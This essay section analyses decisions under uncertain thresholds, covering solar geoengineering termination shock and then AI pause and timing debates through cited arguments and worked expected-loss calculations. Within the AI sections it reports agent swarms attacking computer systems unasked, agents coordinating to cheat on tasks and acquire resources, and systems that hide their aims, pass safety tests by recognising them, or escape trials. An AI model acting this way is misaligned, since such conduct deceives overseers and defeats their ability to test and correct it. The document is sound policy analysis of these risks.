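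Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, argue that people have studied how bad a sudden stop would be but not how likely it is. They think the programme could survive all but the most extreme disasters if a few powerful countries ran it together and kept spare equipment. This is a good answer to the danger of technical failure, but it is less convincing about politics, since the countries' agreement might have to last for generations.

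Break-even analysis shows how much the chance of a sudden stop matters. Suppose Greenland's threshold has not been crossed and is equally likely to lie anywhere from 1.4°C to 3.4°C, and emissions will warm the world to 2.4°C. Without geoengineering, the ice sheet has a 50% chance of crossing its threshold. Geoengineering would hold the temperature at 1.4°C, unless it stopped suddenly and for good, which has probability t. Let the loss of the ice sheet cost 100 units, the speed of the sudden warming 60, and side effects such as changed rainfall 10. The expected losses are

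without geoengineering: 0.5 × 100 = 50

with geoengineering: 10 + t × (50 + 60).

Geoengineering is the better choice if t is below 36%. If the side effects did 40 units of harm, t would have to be below 9%. If they did 10 units of harm but weaker emission cuts let the hidden warming reach 2.9°C, t would have to be below 30%. These harm values are invented, but people who disagree about geoengineering could put in their own and see which one changes the answer.

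### Whether research keeps a choice open

Small outdoor experiments can show how droplets form and spread, but not what decades of haze would do to the monsoon, because the effect of such a brief test would be lost in the ordinary variation of the weather. As with the aquifer, people would learn some of the most important information only after they had taken the risk.

Supporters see research as a way to keep an option open for later generations. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million for such work in 2025, including some small outdoor experiments. Opponents fear that research will create companies and agencies with an interest in deployment, which would then be harder to reject. In 2024, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers recommended a moratorium on deployment but not on all research.

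Geoengineering might also come too late to save some climate systems if it is delayed until the signs of tipping are clearer. In a climate model that Pflüger and colleagues (2024) used, geoengineering introduced abruptly late in the century cooled the surface but did not restore the weakened Atlantic circulation.

| | Supporters | Opponents | What would expose the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
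| Probabilities | Tipping is a serious danger, and good planning makes a sudden stop unlikely | No agreement can be relied on for generations | The break-even probability of a sudden stop |
| Losses | Losing ice sheets and reefs would be worse than the side effects | Side effects could ruin harvests in countries that had no say | Expected losses for each region, as well as for the world |
| Learning | Research can reveal the main dangers in time | Only deployment would reveal the worst ones | Asking which research results would change the decision |
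| Irreversibility | Ice sheets won't regrow, but a programme can be phased out slowly | A programme that hides a lot of warming is dangerous to stop | Option value, counted for deploying and for waiting |

### An unknown point of no return in AI

In AI, the rising quantity is capability, and the threshold is the level at which people could no longer correct the systems or switch them off. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues in *The Problem* (2024) that AI will not stop at human ability. It expects AI to advance fairly quickly to superintelligence, which substantially surpasses people in every capacity. In about a year, AI systems for the board game Go progressed from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. If general ability rises as quickly, people will have little time to study systems near the threshold before more capable ones pass it.

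MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. Anyone who shares that estimate has a strong case for stopping on expected loss alone, without needing a rule against taking tiny risks.

Other people who are worried about AI give lower figures. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, puts the chance that "we all die" at about 50%. In a comment in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Drake Thomas, who works at the AI company Anthropic, gives about 40% for an outcome at least roughly as bad as extinction. Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, reports that most AI experts in one survey gave at least 10% for extinction or something equivalent. These figures are judgements about an event with no close precedent, so they are more like the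 farmers' priors than a pump's failure rate.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argues in *AI pause: the case for ASAP* (2026) that nobody can tell how dangerous the newest models are, and that by the time people are confident about the danger, it will be very late to start arranging a pause. This case for stopping doesn't depend on a high estimate of the danger. If each month of progress had a 2% chance of crossing the threshold and a pause took six months to arrange, the world would run about an 11% risk after deciding to stop.

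Some commenters on Grace's post doubt that a pause would take long to arrange, since governments can act quickly when frightened. One thinks there is about a 50% chance that an early pause would make a later one less likely, because the early pause might have little visible benefit or let China catch up. Grace thinks a first pause would make the next one easier, since people would know a pause was possible.

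AI systems have shown some warning signs, unlike the wells in the aquifer story. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own, attacked computer systems without being asked to. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that agents also coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources.

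Such incidents are evidence that AI systems can behave dangerously while people can still stop them. They don't show how much more capable a system would have to be before people could no longer stop it. A period without incidents would be weak evidence of safety, because a system capable of hiding its aims might have a reason to do so.

### What delay would cost

The philosopher Nick Bostrom objects to comparing AI development with Russian roulette. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares it instead to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that they would have 1,400 if medicine could keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence would kill everyone with probability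 x, launching it raises their life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching, but people could also wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence, m₁ the chance after a successful launch, and s the continuous yearly rate at which the risk of a launch falls. If only life expectancy matters, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

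p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s).

At that point, the expected life-years gained from a safer launch no longer exceed those lost to deaths before it. The table applies the formula to Bostrom's life expectancies and an initial risk of 50%.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

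Bostrom finds the same pattern across a wider range of cases. An early launch is favoured when progress on safety is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small. Waits are longest when progress is between these extremes. They also lengthen if people care less about their thousandth year of life than their fiftieth. This seems likely, since few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once.

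The most important assumption is that only people now alive count. Bostrom says in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. The best delay is much longer if the aim is instead to maximise humanity's chance of long-term survival. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year and safety risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about 38 years, and the risk at launch is 0.9%. The same rate of progress justified a delay of only nine years when only people now alive counted. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence and calls such a position abhorrent in present circumstances. Better estimates of the risk would not settle much of that dispute, because it concerns whose losses to count.

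### Whether a pause could end

A pause has much less option value if nobody can restart development afterwards. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, the LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on a flow of investment that would be hard to revive, so a pause would probably mean an "AI winter". Wolajacy also argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the danger of a very long stop is low, because people are unlikely to forget something so valuable. She compares the worry to that of someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again.

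Suppose a short pause would reduce the risk of catastrophe from an AI launch from 20% to 10%. On Bostrom's figures, life expectancy is 1,120 years if the launch goes ahead now, 1,260 if it follows the pause, and 40 if it never happens. If we ignore deaths during the pause, the pause is worthwhile as long as its chance of becoming permanent is below about 11%. If the pause would instead reduce the risk from 50% to 25%, that limit rises to about 35%. Grace and wolajacy could therefore agree on the danger of AI and still disagree about a pause.

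The argument about investment supports a long delay better than a permanent one. wolajacy accepts that Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, would continue to advance AI. This might make a restart cheaper over time. A legal ban could last longer, but it would not be irreversible like extinction, because later generations could repeal it.

A company that stops alone may also lose its lead. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, would prefer a global pause lasting decades. If that fails, he wants the most safety-minded companies to keep going until the last safe moment, then use their lead, perhaps six months, for research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), which they could do with very advanced AI. But the plan requires them to recognise the last safe moment, and they don't know where the threshold is. Stopping earlier gives them a margin for error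 but means they do the research with less advanced systems.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) suggests that a company could stop training more capable models, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume training if others did not follow. This would limit what the company lost by stopping alone. Irving acknowledges that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding.

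### When extra time would teach the most

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes between the abilities to make AI safer, judge how risky it is and restrain its development. Restraint is most useful when it gives people time to improve the other two. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. He believes researchers could learn enough from present models in an extra year or two to reduce the danger greatly, so he wants to slow progress without halting it.

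Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study a system that is ready to become superintelligent but has not yet been released. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years. This works only if the system is safe to study. Someone who thinks control could be lost in the laboratory would object that the pause might come after the threshold has been crossed.

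Bostrom also models safety tests in which a system's chance of failing equals its risk of causing a catastrophe. The developers begin by giving equal probabilities to seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, with an average of 50%. If the system doesn't change between tests, one pass lowers the average to 20% and a second to 12%. They should therefore use the results to choose when to launch, instead of fixing a date in advance. But if a dangerous system could recognise the tests and behave well until they were over, a pass would be little evidence of its safety.

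### Can safety work make the fall worse?

Safety research itself may carry a danger. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would help her climb but not prevent the fall, so giving it to her would only make her fall from higher. Their argument about AI has four premises:

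1. A serious failure will happen.
2. The more powerful the AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures make the AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something that they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not take the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask which premise their readers would reject.

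Suppose AI gains one unit of power each year, and the first failure does as much damage as the AI's power at the time. With a 20% chance of failure each year, the expected damage is 5 units. Safety work that halves the yearly chance raises the expected damage to 10 units, because the failure comes later, when the AI is more powerful. But this assumes that the danger lasts until something fails. If the danger ends after ten years, because people either stop making AI more powerful or learn to control it, the expected damage is 3.4 units without the safety work and 3.0 with it. The safety work also lowers the chance of any failure from 89% to 65%.

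The argument therefore depends mainly on the first premise. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety can improve fast enough to avoid failure. Safety relies on fallible people and devices, near-perfect safety gets harder and harder to achieve, and even if safety and danger stay evenly matched, danger will sometimes get ahead. These are good reasons to doubt that people can control increasingly powerful AI forever. They are weaker if people can stop increasing AI's power at some level, since the safety work then has to last only until they stop.

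Their argument also assumes that damage keeps growing with power. If extinction is the worst possible outcome, failures stop getting worse once AI is powerful enough to cause it. A small early failure might still be useful if it persuaded people to stop. But nobody can be sure the first failure will be small, which is a reason not to leave out safety measures in the hope of a warning.

### Precaution and cost-benefit analysis in law

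Lawyers disagree about what regulators should do when experts warn of a catastrophe but cannot measure its probability. In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, Alasdair Phillips-Robins (2022) argues that US agencies should use cost-benefit analysis. He rejects the idea that some probabilities are too uncertain to estimate, because regulators have to make decisions anyway, and those decisions imply some view of the odds. He would also require a written justification alongside the numbers, since calculations about tiny chances of enormous losses are unreliable. In his view, agencies shouldn't ignore a danger just because its probability falls below an arbitrary cut-off.

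Tokson argues that the risk from AI justifies using maximin. He was replying to writers who thought estimates of extinction risk were too uncertain to justify regulation. He thinks people can estimate three probabilities and multiply them: that researchers will build superhuman AI, that it will have the wrong goals, and that it will then destroy humanity.

Such estimates can support very different policies. The chance of extinction is 9.6% if the three probabilities are 80%, 30% and 40%, but 0.5% if they are 50%, 10% and 10%. Using maximin avoids the disagreement only if regulation has no catastrophic worst case of its own. That is plausible for the basic safety requirements Tokson supports, but less so for a complete halt, which Amodei fears could leave AI in the hands of authoritarian governments.

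The legal positions are closer than they look. Tokson accepts that regulation may be unjustified if its uncertain costs outweigh its uncertain benefits, and Phillips-Robins doesn't want agencies to rely on numbers alone. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kim Kaivanto, 2025) shows how one calculation can accommodate both concerns. A regulator compares the expected cost of wrongly blocking a technology with the expected cost of wrongly allowing it. The regulator should block the technology if the first is much smaller, allow it if the first is much larger, and otherwise wait and monitor. If the available science can't distinguish safe technologies from dangerous ones, the middle range disappears and the regulator should avoid the mistake with the higher expected cost.

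Kaivanto recommends regulatory sandboxes, which are trials of limited size and length, because they keep the harm from a mistake small enough for regulators to wait and learn. A sandbox suits an AI program that assesses loans, since the regulator can limit how many people the program affects. A sandbox offers much less protection against a system that might escape from the trial.

### A line that companies can measure

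On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and companies would need evidence of adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity to set the limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values are better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, the same as in a choice among ten equally likely options.

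The proposal doesn't require anyone to know the level of capability at which people would lose control. The companies could agree on a limit because everyone can check whether someone has crossed it, which is also why the water board might adopt 40 metres as a working limit. A company that stops at a shared limit is also at less of a disadvantage than one that stops alone.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text.

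Kaplan's objection is serious because, if it is right, a company could approach the dangerous threshold without approaching the agreed limit. In the aquifer, the depth of the water table determines whether salt gets in. Perplexity is more like the electricity bill for the pumps, which usually rises as the water table falls but can stay low if the farmers buy better pumps. A combination of measures would be harder to evade, though companies would have to agree on how to weigh them.

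Raising the limits in small steps brings back the problem of accumulating risks. Evidence of safeguards would help only if it could show that a system was too dangerous to proceed with and the companies would then stop.

| | For halting or a long pause | For continuing or a short pause | What would expose the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Loss of control is likely, or nobody can show that it is unlikely | The risk is lower, or will soon fall | The risk of extinction at which each side would change its mind |
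| Losses | Extinction would also cost all future generations | Delay costs the lives of people now alive | Expected loss, calculated with and without future generations |
| Learning | Safety research needs much more time, and tests may miss hidden dangers | Researchers learn fastest from the most advanced systems | The best delay under different rates of safety progress |
| Irreversibility | Nobody can undo extinction, but people can end a pause | A pause may become permanent, or a company may lose its lead for good | The break-even chance that development never restarts |
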